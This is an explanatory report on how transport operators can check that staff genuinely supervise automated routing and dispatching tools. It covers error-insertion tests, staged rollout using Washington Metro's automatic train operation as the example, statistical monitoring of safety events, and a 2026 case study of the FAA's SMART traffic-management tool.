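Railways have used automation to set routes for decades, and a few good studies have examined the signallers who supervise it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2015), in *Impact of automation*, compared three levels of automation in a signalling simulator. Signallers set every route themselves, sent trains along predefined paths, or supervised a program that set routes from the timetable. Their workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption, and performance varied least between signallers at the highest level of automation. This is evidence in favour of automation, but the main question was how well the railway ran, not whether signallers caught the program's bad decisions.

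The best public figures on AI dispatching tools are DB InfraGO's from the Frankfurt area. They show how often dispatchers followed the advice, but not how many of the rejected recommendations were bad or how many bad ones dispatchers followed. There appears to be even less research on bus dispatchers. Until someone measures this for rail and bus dispatchers, operators have to rely on aviation and laboratory research, and test their own staff.

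### What an acceptance rate can't show

Operators usually have plenty of data on how often staff accept a tool's advice. Some present a rate below 100% as proof that staff are checking. An invented example shows why this is a mistake. A tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad, and staff reject 60:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 94% | 94% |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 12 | 2 |
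| Good recommendations rejected | 48 | 58 |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 8 | 18 |
| Share of bad recommendations caught | 60% | 10% |

Both teams have the same acceptance rate, but Team A is a useful barrier and Team B is hardly one. Choosing 60 recommendations to reject at random would catch 1.2 of the bad ones on average.

Reviewing past decisions is of limited help. If experts examined 100 of each team's accepted recommendations, they would expect to find about one bad one among Team A's and two among Team B's, and chance could easily reverse that order. The experts might also share the teams' blind spots, particularly if they use the same recorded data.

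A better method is to insert known errors into a simulation. Airport security already does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags to see whether screeners report them. If an operator inserts 40 errors and staff catch 24, their true detection rate is probably between 45% and 74%. If they catch four, it is probably between 4% and 23%, so the two ranges don't overlap even though both are wide.

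The errors have to be rare, because people check more carefully when every fifth recommendation is wrong. At the 2% rate in the example, 40 errors require 2,000 recommendations. Twenty managers could each handle 100 recommendations in a four-hour session and would see two errors on average. The managers will still know they are in a simulator and will probably be more alert than on an ordinary shift, so the result is best treated as an optimistic estimate.

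The inserted errors should resemble the tool's real weaknesses, such as an old weather file, a sector limit from yesterday's layout or eight flights missing from a count. Some should be omissions, where staff have to notice a problem the tool hasn't flagged. Tests need to cover quiet nights as well as storms, because boredom and overload can both make people miss things. The operator should not use individual scores for discipline, or staff will learn to reject anything that looks slightly odd. They would then catch more errors, but the tool would be useless, so the operator should always record how many good recommendations they reject as well.

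### Conditions for a real check

#### Time and workload

The operator should start by measuring how long a proper check takes. If it takes three minutes, one manager can check 20 recommendations an hour. On a calm day the tool produces ten an hour, which leaves time to spare. In a storm it produces 60, so the manager can either check a third of them properly or spend one minute on each. Either way, most of the check's protection is lost, even though the procedure hasn't changed.

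An operator can add staff, have the tool produce fewer recommendations, or have software reject those that break a firm limit before anyone sees them. The operator can also direct people's attention to the recommendations that could do the most harm. Something other than the tool needs to rank them, because a tool that has missed eight flights will rank the resulting overload as harmless.

Monitoring takes effort even when nothing goes wrong, as the CODA controllers found. Returning the task to the operator from time to time prevents complacency, according to the experiments summarised in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*. A control centre could have managers plan by hand for an hour each week during moderate traffic, which would also preserve the skills they need if the tool fails.

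#### Independent information

More time does not help if the manager's screen shows the same error as the tool, as in the earlier storm example. The manager needs a count from another source, or at least a telephone call to the receiving sector. Controllers often have information that the tool lacks, such as a pilot's report of turbulence, and the procedure should give them an easy way to pass it on.

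#### Authority

Staff must be able to reject a recommendation without asking permission, and they must have a safe alternative. Informal pressure can remove this authority even if the rules grant it. If a manager has to explain every rejection at the end of the shift but no acceptances, accepting is safer for the manager's career. Airline staff create similar pressure when they phone to complain about a delay.

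#### Training

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's Act requires providers of high-risk AI to enable the people who oversee it to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much. The paper criticises the provision as vague. Awareness is also a low standard, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions don't prevent the bias. An hour-long presentation on the subject will therefore probably change little.

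Practice with a faulty tool seems to help people check its advice. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained some of their 24 participants on an aid that occasionally failed. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, although not always enough. Traffic staff should therefore see the tool's typical errors in a simulator before they face them at work, and again at regular intervals.

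#### A record of reasons

Recording why staff reject recommendations can reveal faults in the tool. Ten rejections marked "sector already full" in one month, for example, would suggest a problem with how the tool counts aircraft. Recording a reason has to be quick, because extra effort discourages staff from rejecting recommendations. They could pick from a short list of reasons and add a brief note later if needed. The system could also ask for a reason after a random sample of acceptances, so that rejecting isn't always slower.

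### Do explanations help?

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce blind trust in the tool, largely because they can also persuade people to accept bad advice. Developers often propose them so that a manager can see why the tool recommends a route and notice when the reason is wrong.

MAHALO tested three levels of explanation. The first showed only the proposed heading, as a line on the radar display. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The third added text, including the program's target distance between the two aircraft. More explanation had no consistent effect. In some cases it lowered acceptance, apparently because controllers could see more easily that the target distance differed from the one they preferred.

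The researchers had expected explanations to make controllers more receptive, but they concluded that this was the wrong aim. An explanation should help people decide whether a solution suits the situation, and sometimes they should refuse it. Lower acceptance could therefore mean that an explanation works. MAHALO's results don't confirm this either, because nobody measured whether the advice that controllers rejected was unsuitable.

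Westin, Borst and Hilburn warned in 2015 that well-designed explanations can build trust and, as a side effect, conceal the automation's errors. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easy compared with working it out alone. That difference is a useful guide for designers. Here are two invented explanations of the same reroute:

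- "This route minimises total delay. Confidence: 93%."
- "This route adds 12 flights to the eastern sector between 14:00 and 15:00, for a total of 34. The limit is 35. Last traffic update: 13:10."

The first gives the manager nothing to check, and the percentage makes it sound authoritative. The second lets the manager compare a number with the sector's own count and check whether the update time is too old. It also shows that the plan leaves room for only one more flight.

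Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance, according to the same paper. A manager could mark the sectors they expect to overload, then compare them with the tool's list. This would take too long to do for every recommendation in a storm, but it could work for the largest reroutes, or for a few decisions each shift to keep managers in practice.

### What pilots and controllers want

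*AI Must Support, Not Replace* (De Vos, 2026) reports on a joint paper by two pilots' organisations, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations. They accept AI as a support tool but insist that people keep command and make the final decisions. They want AI systems to offer options instead of directives, be open to scrutiny and always let pilots override them.

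They also argue that authority and accountability must go together. A manager who has ten seconds for each recommendation can't reasonably be blamed for a bad one. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

IFATCA similarly says in its automation policy that controllers should keep overall control and remain active users of the system. IFATCA is a professional federation, not a union, and national controllers' unions may go further. The wider aviation workforce seems cautious rather than hostile. In an EASA survey, professionals gave eight hypothetical uses of AI an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7, and two-thirds rejected at least one, according to Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics*. Their concerns included loss of skills.

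One of the pilots' demands conflicts with a possible remedy for fatigue. The two organisations want strict limits on eye tracking and other physical monitoring, because employers could use the data for discipline or surveillance. CODA depends on this kind of data to detect when a controller is struggling. The two aims are compatible only if monitoring is voluntary and managers cannot access the data.

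### The case for automating more

Supporters of more automation draw the opposite conclusion from the same research on human weakness. If people are poor at watching for rare errors, they are poorly suited to supervising a very reliable machine. Fatigue, boredom and distraction don't affect software. Germany's DLR says in *DARWIN* that AI assistants will allow flights with fewer pilots at equal or greater safety, and that flight trials of an early version reduced workload. DLR helps to develop the technology, so its claim needs independent confirmation.

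A poor human check can also do harm. Return to the two teams, and suppose that 5% of the plans staff make in place of a rejected recommendation are themselves bad:

```
no human check     20 bad plans
Team A             20 − 12 + (60 × 0.05)  =  11 bad plans
Team B             20 −  2 + (60 × 0.05)  =  21 bad plans
```

Team A almost halves the number of bad plans. Team B makes the operation slightly worse than if the tool acted alone, so a safety case that counts Team B as a barrier is wrong.

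Transport already relies on machines that people may not overrule in normal operation. An interlocking does not offer the signaller options, and TCAS takes priority over a controller's instructions. A rule that automation should never give directives would make both less safe. But these systems do narrow jobs that engineers can specify exactly and test thoroughly, and neither depends on a learned model of weather or regional traffic.

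The case for removing the human check is much weaker for a flow or dispatching tool, because nobody can yet write down everything that makes a plan safe. Software can take over the checks that have a definite answer, such as counting flights against a sector limit, and will do them better than a tired manager. People are then free to look for problems the formula leaves out. If a simulation shows that they rarely catch these problems, the operator should reduce traffic, add staff or restrict the tool until they do, and should not rely on the human check in its safety case.

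## Introduce the system in stages and monitor it

Some faults appear only when real staff use a tool on real traffic. An operator that introduces the tool in stages can find them while few journeys depend on it. Each stage needs a condition for moving on and a trigger for going back. The operator should write both down before the stage begins, because managers under pressure to finish can otherwise find reasons to continue.

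### From replay to wider use

| Stage | What it can reveal | Before moving on | What triggers a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past days | Crashes, broken limits and poor forecasts on known traffic | The tool meets its requirements on days its developers did not use, including bad ones | A broken limit sends the tool back to its developers |
| Shadow mode | Late or missing live data, slow responses, differences from what staff decide | Experts have reviewed the differences, and the trial has covered the conditions the tool will work in | Harmful recommendations that nobody can explain |
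| Advice to a few trained staff | Misunderstandings, missed errors, lack of time to check | Staff catch enough inserted errors and can still work without the tool | Staff act on a harmful recommendation, or their workload rises |
| Limited area | Effects on real traffic and on neighbouring areas | Safety measures have held long enough to detect a stated increase | A measure passes its threshold, or the tool contributes to a serious event |
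| Wider use | Rare conditions, and effects of one area on another | Each new area passes the same checks as the first | The same triggers, or conditions outside those tested |

Shadow mode produces a list of disagreements between the tool and the staff. In a hypothetical 90-day trial, a flow tool proposes 400 reroutes, and managers make much the same decision in 340 cases. Controllers then review the other 60 without knowing which plan came from the tool. They prefer the tool's plan in 35 cases and the manager's in 22, and judge the tool's plan unsafe in three. Engineers should explain those three cases before anyone acts on the tool's advice, even though controllers preferred the tool's plan more often than the manager's.

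Like replay, shadow mode can't show how traffic would respond to the system's advice, because nobody follows it. A trial from April to June also provides no evidence about how the system performs in snow.

While the tool is running in a limited area, the operator should measure the neighbouring areas too. A tool that relieves one sector by moving traffic into the next will look successful if the operator counts overloads only in the first. The operator also needs a practical way to go back, so it should keep the old method working and delay any staff cuts or faster timetables that depend on the tool.

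Deutsche Bahn is also introducing its partly machine-learned dispatching assistant in stages. The published pilot results cover punctuality and dispatchers' acceptance of the advice, so they are little help in judging whether each stage was safe.

### Washington Metro's return to automatic driving

Washington Metro's operators drove trains by hand for 15 years after the Fort Totten collision. The system returned to automatic train operation in stages in 2024 and 2025. It used conventional automation, but the staged introduction is well documented. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) runs the trains, and the independent Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC) had to agree to each extension.

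Preliminary tests took place on the Red Line in April 2023, with a WMSC inspector aboard the last of five test trains, according to WMSC's *ATO Testing Observation* (2023). WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024) reports that WMATA's draft plan kept manual driving for conditions that included slippery rails, work crews on the track and trains sharing a single track in both directions.

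WMSC approved automatic passenger service on the Red Line on 9 December 2024, and WMATA began it six days later. By late January, trains had run past their stopping point at stations 133 times, 119 of them in automatic mode, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025). Some trains stopped short, and some entered stations above the 42 mph limit. An overrun can leave passengers unable to get on or off, and the train could hit people working on the track.

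WMATA suspected that operators were causing overruns by pressing two buttons, one that stopped automatic driving and one that cancelled a station stop. On 31 December it restricted use of the first and told operators not to press the second.

In April 2025 WMSC refused to allow automatic service on any other line. WMSC's *Meeting Minutes for 5 13 2025* (2025) list the evidence it wanted, including proof that WMATA was disabling the cancel button, protecting track workers and analysing the causes of overruns. WMSC approved the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May. Blue Line trains still had to run manually, even where they shared track with the Yellow Line, as WMSC's *Red Blue Green and Yellow Line ATO Inspection* (2025) explains.

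WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow* (2025) reports 25 overruns on the Green and Yellow lines in their first ten days of automatic service, compared with 40 on the Red Line. WMSC approved automatic service on the remaining three lines on 12 June, subject to six conditions, and service began on 15 June. One condition was a technical analysis covering at least 180 days of automatic running on all lines.

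The refusal in April shows that a stage can stop a system from advancing. The later steps were quicker, with only 23 days between the second launch and the third. That was long enough to detect a large rise in station overruns, which happened several times a day, but too short to detect one in rarer events. WMSC's approvals covered higher speeds as well as automatic driving, which made it harder to tell which of the two caused a problem.

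*Automatic Train Operations Update* (Sundaram, 2025) reports that WMATA evaluated just over 1,300 station stops in tests before the final launch. In early service on the Green and Yellow lines, trains missed the stopping point about 0.03% of the time. At that rate, a test of 1,300 stops would produce 0.4 overruns on average, and about two in three such tests would produce none. WMSC's *Meeting Minutes for 3 17 2026* (2026) similarly note that Metro's 7000-series cars had run little in automatic mode before the systemwide rollout, so WMATA and WMSC had to learn how the cars behaved in service.

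### Choosing the measures before launch

Fatal accidents are too rare to show whether a tool has made traffic more dangerous. Operators therefore also count safety precursors, events that could lead to an accident but usually don't. They should choose these measures before launch, or they will be tempted to report only the ones that improved.

| Measure | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
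| Sector overloads | Minutes above the limit, and by how many aircraft | Raising the limit makes overloads disappear |
| Losses of separation | Events per 100,000 flight hours, by severity | Automatic detection finds events that staff did not report |
| Signals passed at danger | Events per million train-kilometres, by driving mode | A few events can make the rate jump |
| Workload | Staff ratings and tasks per hour at peak times | A calm average hides overloaded hours |
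| Overrides | Bad advice caught and good advice rejected | The acceptance rate mixes the two |
| Delay | Minutes per journey, with cancellations counted separately | Cancelled journeys drop out of the average |

Each measure needs a baseline from before the launch, preferably covering at least a year so that it includes every season. The operator has to count events the same way before and after the launch, because even simple counts can differ. For example, Sundaram gives 28 automatic overruns on the Green and Yellow lines in nine days, while WTOP gives 25 in the first ten.

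Percentages can hide a problem too. Sundaram reports that Red Line trains stopped at the right place 99.98% of the time. With almost 1.16 million stops, the other 0.02% is about 230 misses.

#### Why delay savings are no evidence of safety

A tool may save time by planning better or by using up safety margins, and the delay figures look the same in both cases.

With automatic operation, Washington's trains have become faster and more punctual but have overrun stations more often. WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) reports that automatic operation cut the average trip from 25 minutes to 23.5 and improved train punctuality by 2.6%. The same slide gives an average of 7.5 station overruns a day. According to WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025), there were 111 overruns in the first ten months of 2024, or about one every three days, when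 operators mostly drove by hand. In the same months of 2025 there were 538.

Automation seems to have reduced a different danger, that of trains passing red signals without permission. WMATA reports that no train in automatic mode did so after the systemwide launch in June 2025. An operator needs to see both results separately, because one could mask the other in a single safety score.

### How long it takes to detect a change

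Suppose an operator wants to know whether a tool has doubled the rate of some event. The operator will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed, and wants about an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. If events are independent, their number in a fixed period follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of any count from the average count.

The operator has to watch for long enough to expect about nine events at the old rate. It then raises the alarm if it counts 15 or more:

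```
rate unchanged,  9 expected:    P(15 or more)  ≈   4%
rate doubled,   18 expected:    P(15 or more)  ≈  79%
```

A threshold of 14 would detect more real increases, but the chance of a false alarm would rise to about 7%. The waiting time depends on how common the event is:

| Events at the old rate | Time to expect nine |
|---|---|
| 2 a week | 4.5 weeks |
| 1 a month | 9 months |
| 1 a year | 9 years |
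| 1 in 10 years | 90 years |

If an event that used to happen once a year became twice as frequent, about nine extra events would occur before the test was complete. Smaller increases take longer to detect. For a 50% rise, the operator needs about 30 expected events, which would take two and a half years at one a month.

Real monitoring is usually less sensitive than this. One storm can cause several overloads, so the events aren't independent. If staff look at the count every week and stop as soon as it seems high, the chance of a false alarm exceeds 5%, unless they use a method designed for repeated checks. The calculation also assumes the operator knows the old rate exactly.

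#### Red signals in Washington

Metro trains passed red signals without permission 12 times in 2025 and 11 times in the first half of 2026. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) calls this a statistically higher rate, an increase of about 83%. The two counts alone are weaker evidence of a real increase than this wording suggests, because if the rate had stayed the same throughout those 18 months, at least 11 of the 23 events would fall in the last six months by chance about 11% of the time.

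A longer baseline strengthens the case. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun Events* (2025) counted 42 overruns since January 2021, less than one a month. At that rate, a half-year as bad as early 2026 would occur by chance only about 2% or 3% of the time.

WMSC had begun focusing its inspections on the problem by April 2026, when its *Automatic Train Protection ATP Cut Out Inspection* (2026) put the year's total at six. That was sensible, since an inspection costs little compared with a collision. An operator should investigate a single serious event without waiting for statistical proof that the rate has risen. The waiting time matters more when a vendor presents a quiet few months as evidence of safety.

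These overruns also show why an operator should monitor more than the automated part of its service. WMATA's figures imply that the overruns happened outside automatic mode, so monitoring only trains in automatic mode would have missed the increase. Less practice at manual driving could be one cause, but WMSC was still investigating in June.

### Monitoring in service

#### Drift in inputs and errors

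A model can get worse without any change to its software, because the traffic changes. Engineers can detect this by comparing current inputs, such as the share of flights using each route, with the training data, and by comparing forecasts with what happened.

Input checks can give an early warning. If an airport opens a new arrival route, the change appears in the data on the first day, whereas the model's average error may take weeks to rise noticeably. But some input changes are harmless, and errors can also grow while the inputs look normal. For example, if a new security check adds ten minutes to boarding, flights leave later even though the schedule stays the same.

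As in testing, engineers should track errors separately for storms, busy hours and other conditions that matter to safety. Managers act to prevent predicted overloads, so a forecast can be right even if the overload never happens. A better test is to compare the predicted and actual entry times of flights that nobody delayed or rerouted.

#### Logs that explain a decision

After an incident, investigators need to reconstruct what the tool recommended, why, and what people did next. The log should contain:

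- the data as the tool received them, with the time of each update
- the versions of the model, the formula and the limits in force
- the recommendation, and any alternatives the tool rejected
- what the user saw, what they did and when
- what happened to the traffic.

In June 2026 a WMSC inspector checked seven cases in which a train had lost its speed commands from the signalling system. An operator can then move the train at up to 15 miles an hour, but only after a controller has confirmed that the track ahead is clear. The inspector spent about ten hours comparing data from the trains with radio recordings and a replay of the control centre's display, and found that one operator had not asked for this confirmation. The inspector needed the radio recordings to find this, because the train's data could show the change of driving mode but not the missing request. Investigators will often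 need to compare an AI tool's log with other records in the same way, so the tool's clock has to agree with those of the other systems.

#### Reports that reach someone who can act

Washington Metro must notify WMSC of 45 types of event within two hours. Between May 2025 and May 2026 it made an average of 321 notifications a month, according to WMSC's *Meeting Minutes for 6 9 26* (2026). An operator using an AI tool should add harmful advice that somebody corrected in time to its list of reportable events, because such cases would not otherwise appear in the accident figures.

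Operators also need to act on the reports they collect. At Metro's Alexandria rail yard, staff had used clips on a control board to stop anyone routing a train into an area where people were working. A new digital board had no equivalent. Staff reported this in March 2021, but Metro made no progress on a fix until WMSC identified the problem that October. Metro has since created a central list that names an owner for each hazard and tracks what that person is doing about it.

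#### Treat every update as a new change

Retraining a model or installing a supplier's update can change how a tool behaves, even if its screens look the same. The operator should therefore assess each retraining or update as a new change and decide which stages to repeat. A small correction might need only a replay and a short period in shadow mode. An update that lets the tool issue instructions directly should go through all the stages again.

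WMATA cautiously tested new software that it hoped would reduce overruns by its 7000-series cars. In November 2025 engineers installed it on two trains and ran them overnight. A train stopped with a distance error at one platform, and the operator had to restart automatic driving. Later a train stopped short on the opposite track at the same station. By June 2026 the update was helping, but WMSC's commissioners doubted that it would prevent every overrun. WMATA had first suspected the buttons, but later analysis also found causes in the brakes, the software and the track.

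A new version can be more accurate on average without being safer. In a hypothetical comparison over 1,000 hours, a retrained model corrects 40 of the old model's bad forecasts but makes 15 new ones. Staff who have learned to allow for the old errors won't expect these. Running the new version in shadow mode beside the old one lets engineers examine those 15 hours before the new version goes live.

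Frequent retraining also undermines the detection test. It takes nine months to detect that an event that happens once a month has become twice as frequent, and a model retrained every month would have changed eight times by then. The operator therefore has to rely more on the checks it makes before each update. Its contract should forbid the supplier from installing an update without permission, and engineers should keep the previous version ready and compatible with current data.

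Changes to settings need the same care. In February 2026 alarms in Metro's control centre suggested that the signalling system might have lost track of a train. WMSC reports that train detection worked throughout and that a temporary configuration staff had installed the night before caused the alarms. Metro responded by requiring staff who make such changes to stay until service begins and check the system's status with the control centre.

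A larger step needs its own approval, even if it builds on a system already in use. WMATA's board was due to vote in April 2026 on a plan to fully automate the Red Line. WMSC told FOX 5 DC that the next level of automation would have to complete safety certification before carrying passengers (*WMATA to vote on budget plan that includes Red Line automation*, 2026).

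## Applying the steps: the FAA's SMART tool in 2026

SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories, went from a signed contract to nationwide use in less than five months. The FAA has explained what the tool is for and who reviews its output, but it has published very little about its testing, so outsiders can check only some of the assurance steps.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
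|---|---|
| 22 June | The FAA announces a 12-year contract with Air Space Intelligence, worth about $875 million |
| 21 September | Limited use begins around Washington's three main airports |
| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers ask the FAA to pause the tool |
| 13 October | 23 House Democrats ask for an independent audit |
| 10 November | The FAA extends the tool to all 22 en-route control centres |
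| 13 November | A network failure leads to a nationwide ground stop |
| 24 November | 24 House Democrats ask for evidence that the FAA validated the tool |
| 1 December | FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford tells a House subcommittee that validation is continuing |

Early reporting by The Air Current described a project that Bedford led personally and that Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing to work on. Ogozalek and Pawlyk reported in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (2026) that, according to one participant, the project did not focus on "safety critical functions".

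The FAA first planned a cautious start for SMART. Flying's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reports that the tool would begin in en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. Broderick's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* adds that its use would expand as the agency validated the process. FedScoop reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said "We slow roll this" at the launch and suggested that travellers might not notice a change by Christmas. The nationwide expansion came seven weeks after the launch.

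### Two platforms under one contract

The contract also pays for Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will replace the ageing system that the FAA's command centre uses to balance demand with capacity. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes SMART as an enhancement within FMDS that coordinates schedules and flight paths before aircraft depart. The $875 million therefore covers both platforms over 12 years, although lawmakers and news reports often give it as the price of SMART alone.

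According to MeriTalk, Bedford told the House subcommittee that the FAA had picked out SMART as something it could test with airlines while FMDS is unfinished. For now, SMART works alongside the older systems. Once FMDS is running, SMART will use its data, and command centre managers will use FMDS to adjust schedules and flight paths. Evidence from 2026 won't cover that arrangement, so the FAA should assess the connection between SMART and FMDS as a new change.

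The FAA also has two aims for SMART that could conflict. It promises to ease controllers' workload, while its undated fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says the tool will make the most of existing capacity and create room for new airlines, cargo operators and air taxis. A better traffic plan can serve either aim, but if the FAA uses it to add flights, controllers may end up as busy as before.

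### What is known about the data and the models

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes, airport capacity and controller staffing. MeriTalk also lists air traffic control communications, which could mean digital messages or recorded speech. Recorded speech would need a separate model to transcribe it.

With so many streams, some of the data will often be late or wrong. Suppose each of 200 streams is correct 99.9% of the time and fails independently. All 200 would then be correct only 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). Testers need to know which streams the tool can work without and whether staff can see when one is missing.

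False data is another concern. On the day SMART launched, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported gaps in how the FAA handles jamming and spoofing. FMDS uses real-time position updates, so its developers will have to deal with both, and so will SMART's developers if their tool relies on the same updates.

The FAA calls SMART's technology predictive AI and says the platform runs in the cloud and continually updates its forecasts. SMART plans hours, days and weeks ahead, and officials hope to predict conditions up to six months in advance. Forecasts over different periods need separate tests. A forecast for next spring can use airline schedules and typical weather, but it can't predict when or where a particular thunderstorm will form.

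The FAA does not appear to have published SMART's model type, training data or error rates, or said whether the model changes in service. It also does not appear to have published the formula that ranks one route above another, or said whether the tool must keep the receiving sector within its limit. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI". That suggests a narrow forecasting tool, but the description is of little use to a safety engineer.

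Some House Democrats fear that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually refers to language models inventing facts, and no public evidence shows that SMART uses a language model to make its recommendations. An ordinary forecasting model can still produce numbers that are plausible but wrong, so the lawmakers have good reason to ask about accuracy either way.

### The path of a recommendation

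A recommendation passes through several people before it affects a flight, as Ryan explains in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026):

1. FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and forward scheduling recommendations.
2. The Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, receives them and sends them to individual control facilities.
3. Local managers decide whether to carry them out.
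4. Controllers remain responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

This would put SMART at Level 1 on EASA's scale. The reviewers need independent information and enough time to catch errors, but the FAA has not said what they use besides SMART's forecast or how long they have.

Officials have also described the tool's use in other ways. In AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*, Duffy said a controller would get a notice, an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict, to change a flight path slightly. Shepardson reported a plan to start by rescheduling flights cancelled because of bad weather. In December, Bedford said the FAA was validating SMART with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit.

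One platform could do all of these things, but they don't all pass through the same checks. When an airline uses a route suggested by SMART, it files the route with the FAA as a flight plan, and it is not clear whether the specialists and local managers review the suggestion first. A safety case for SMART would have to cover each use separately.

### What 180 reroutes show

The FAA's main published result is that SMART helped to reroute 180 flights between 21 September and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. In total, that makes:

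```
180 flights / 50 days      =  3.6 flights a day
180 × 10 minutes           =  30 hours
180 × 80 gallons           =  14,400 gallons, or slightly less
```

These figures are at least consistent with each other, since eighty gallons in ten minutes is 480 gallons an hour, a plausible rate for an airliner. But they describe a small trial, because the three Washington-area airports handle far more than four flights a day.

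The FAA has not published the baseline for the savings, which could be each flight's original plan or an estimate of what would have happened in the storm. The average also covers only the rerouted flights. If rerouting ten flights saved each of them ten minutes but delayed 40 others by three minutes each, the ten would save 100 minutes and the others would lose 120. The average for the rerouted flights would still be a saving of ten minutes.

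It would also help to know how many recommendations staff rejected, and why. The 180 flights could come from 185 recommendations or from 1,000.

None of the published figures measures safety. The FAA could have reported sector overloads, controller workload or losses of separation alongside the fuel savings. Even if all 180 reroutes were harmless, the true rate of harmful reroutes could still be as high as about 1.7% by the rule of three, or higher if several flights avoided the same storm.

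Fifty days is also too short to detect most changes in safety. An event that normally happens once a month in the Washington area would be expected 1.6 times in that period, but the test described earlier for a doubled rate needs nine. The trial ran in early autumn, so it provides little evidence about snow or the peak of the summer thunderstorm season.

### The FAA's case

The FAA argues mainly that staff review SMART's recommendations and that controllers keep aircraft apart without it. Bedford says the software is separate from the systems installed in towers and en-route centres. If SMART stopped, the controllers' radar displays and radios should keep working.

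This is a good answer to the fear that SMART could directly disrupt air traffic control, but a weaker one to the risk that an approved plan overloads a sector. The FAA links planning to safety in its fact sheet, where it says of controllers' work on separation, "SMART helps them do that." If SMART's plans can make this work easier, a wrong plan can also make it harder.

Dave Riley, a controller who retired in 2020 after more than 20 years at the FAA, plays down the danger because people will still keep the aircraft apart. He also doubts that SMART will do much to ease the controller shortage, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. The FAA is still thousands of certified controllers short, which limits how well controllers can serve as the last safeguard.

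### Controllers and airlines

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, said at the launch that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART", and therefore declined to judge the tool's effect on its members. The FAA may have consulted individual controllers, but leaving out their union makes it more likely that a hazard analysis will miss how a plan looks to controllers working a busy sector.

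Representative Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, went further in December. He said that if SMART really had no tactical role and left controllers' procedures unchanged, the main aviation labour groups should be saying so, but "we are hearing the opposite". His reported remarks include no example of a changed procedure.

Airlines for America, the trade association for the major US airlines, has supported the project since June. It praised the FAA's willingness to work with airlines and said in September that SMART could improve safety, capacity and efficiency. Despite this public support, some airlines apparently had doubts. Lawmakers cited a Politico article on airline worries, published three days before the launch, in which industry officials questioned whether the tool was ready to transform flight operations immediately.

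An airline can want better flow management and still think this tool needs more work. It may also worry about who will control its schedule. Bedford told a Senate hearing earlier in the year that the FAA needed to manage traffic, "rather than rely on commercial airlines to simply schedule however they want".

Others question whether software built for airline dispatchers can plan traffic for the whole country. Rose reports that Alaska Airlines' dispatchers also doubted Air Space Intelligence's earlier tool but came to accept it as a decision aid. Their experience is encouraging, but SMART also has to account for airlines that would lose time under its plan.

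### What the lawmakers asked

The letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), put 18 questions to Duffy and Bedford and asked for answers by 19 October. Several concern documents that the FAA either has or doesn't have:

- Did an official make a formal in-service decision before the launch?
- Did the FAA complete and sign a safety risk management document, and did it waive or shorten any steps to meet the launch date?
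- How accurate are the models, including in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage?
- Did the department classify SMART as high-impact AI under the White House memorandum M-25-21?
- Can specialists and controllers override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and does anyone log the result?
- Which measures will decide whether the 90-day evaluation has succeeded, and who will carry it out?

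These questions match the assurance steps closely. The FAA could answer most of them by releasing records, without revealing the company's code. The questions matter more because the FAA regulates its own air traffic service.

Other parts of the letter are less persuasive. The signatories mention recent cybersecurity incidents involving other companies' AI systems, but don't connect them to SMART's design. They also say several sources told them that frontline staff had learned of the rollout a few days in advance or not at all. If true, this would be a serious failure, particularly since overworked staff are more prone to automation bias. But the sources are anonymous, and training records would be better evidence.

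The lawmakers also asked why the FAA had started around Washington, where the January 2025 collision happened. The FAA can learn from more traffic in a busy area, but starting in a simpler one would have limited the effect of early mistakes. The FAA does not appear to have published its reasons.

Virginia's Don Beyer, who helped lead the letter, had called on launch day for the FAA to suspend SMART. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. He still wanted feedback from controllers and independently verified testing.

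#### The request for an audit

On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the GAO to audit SMART and FMDS. They wanted it to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments, its plans to test and certify the systems, and its training for staff. They also asked whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability, and whether it had a process for continuous monitoring.

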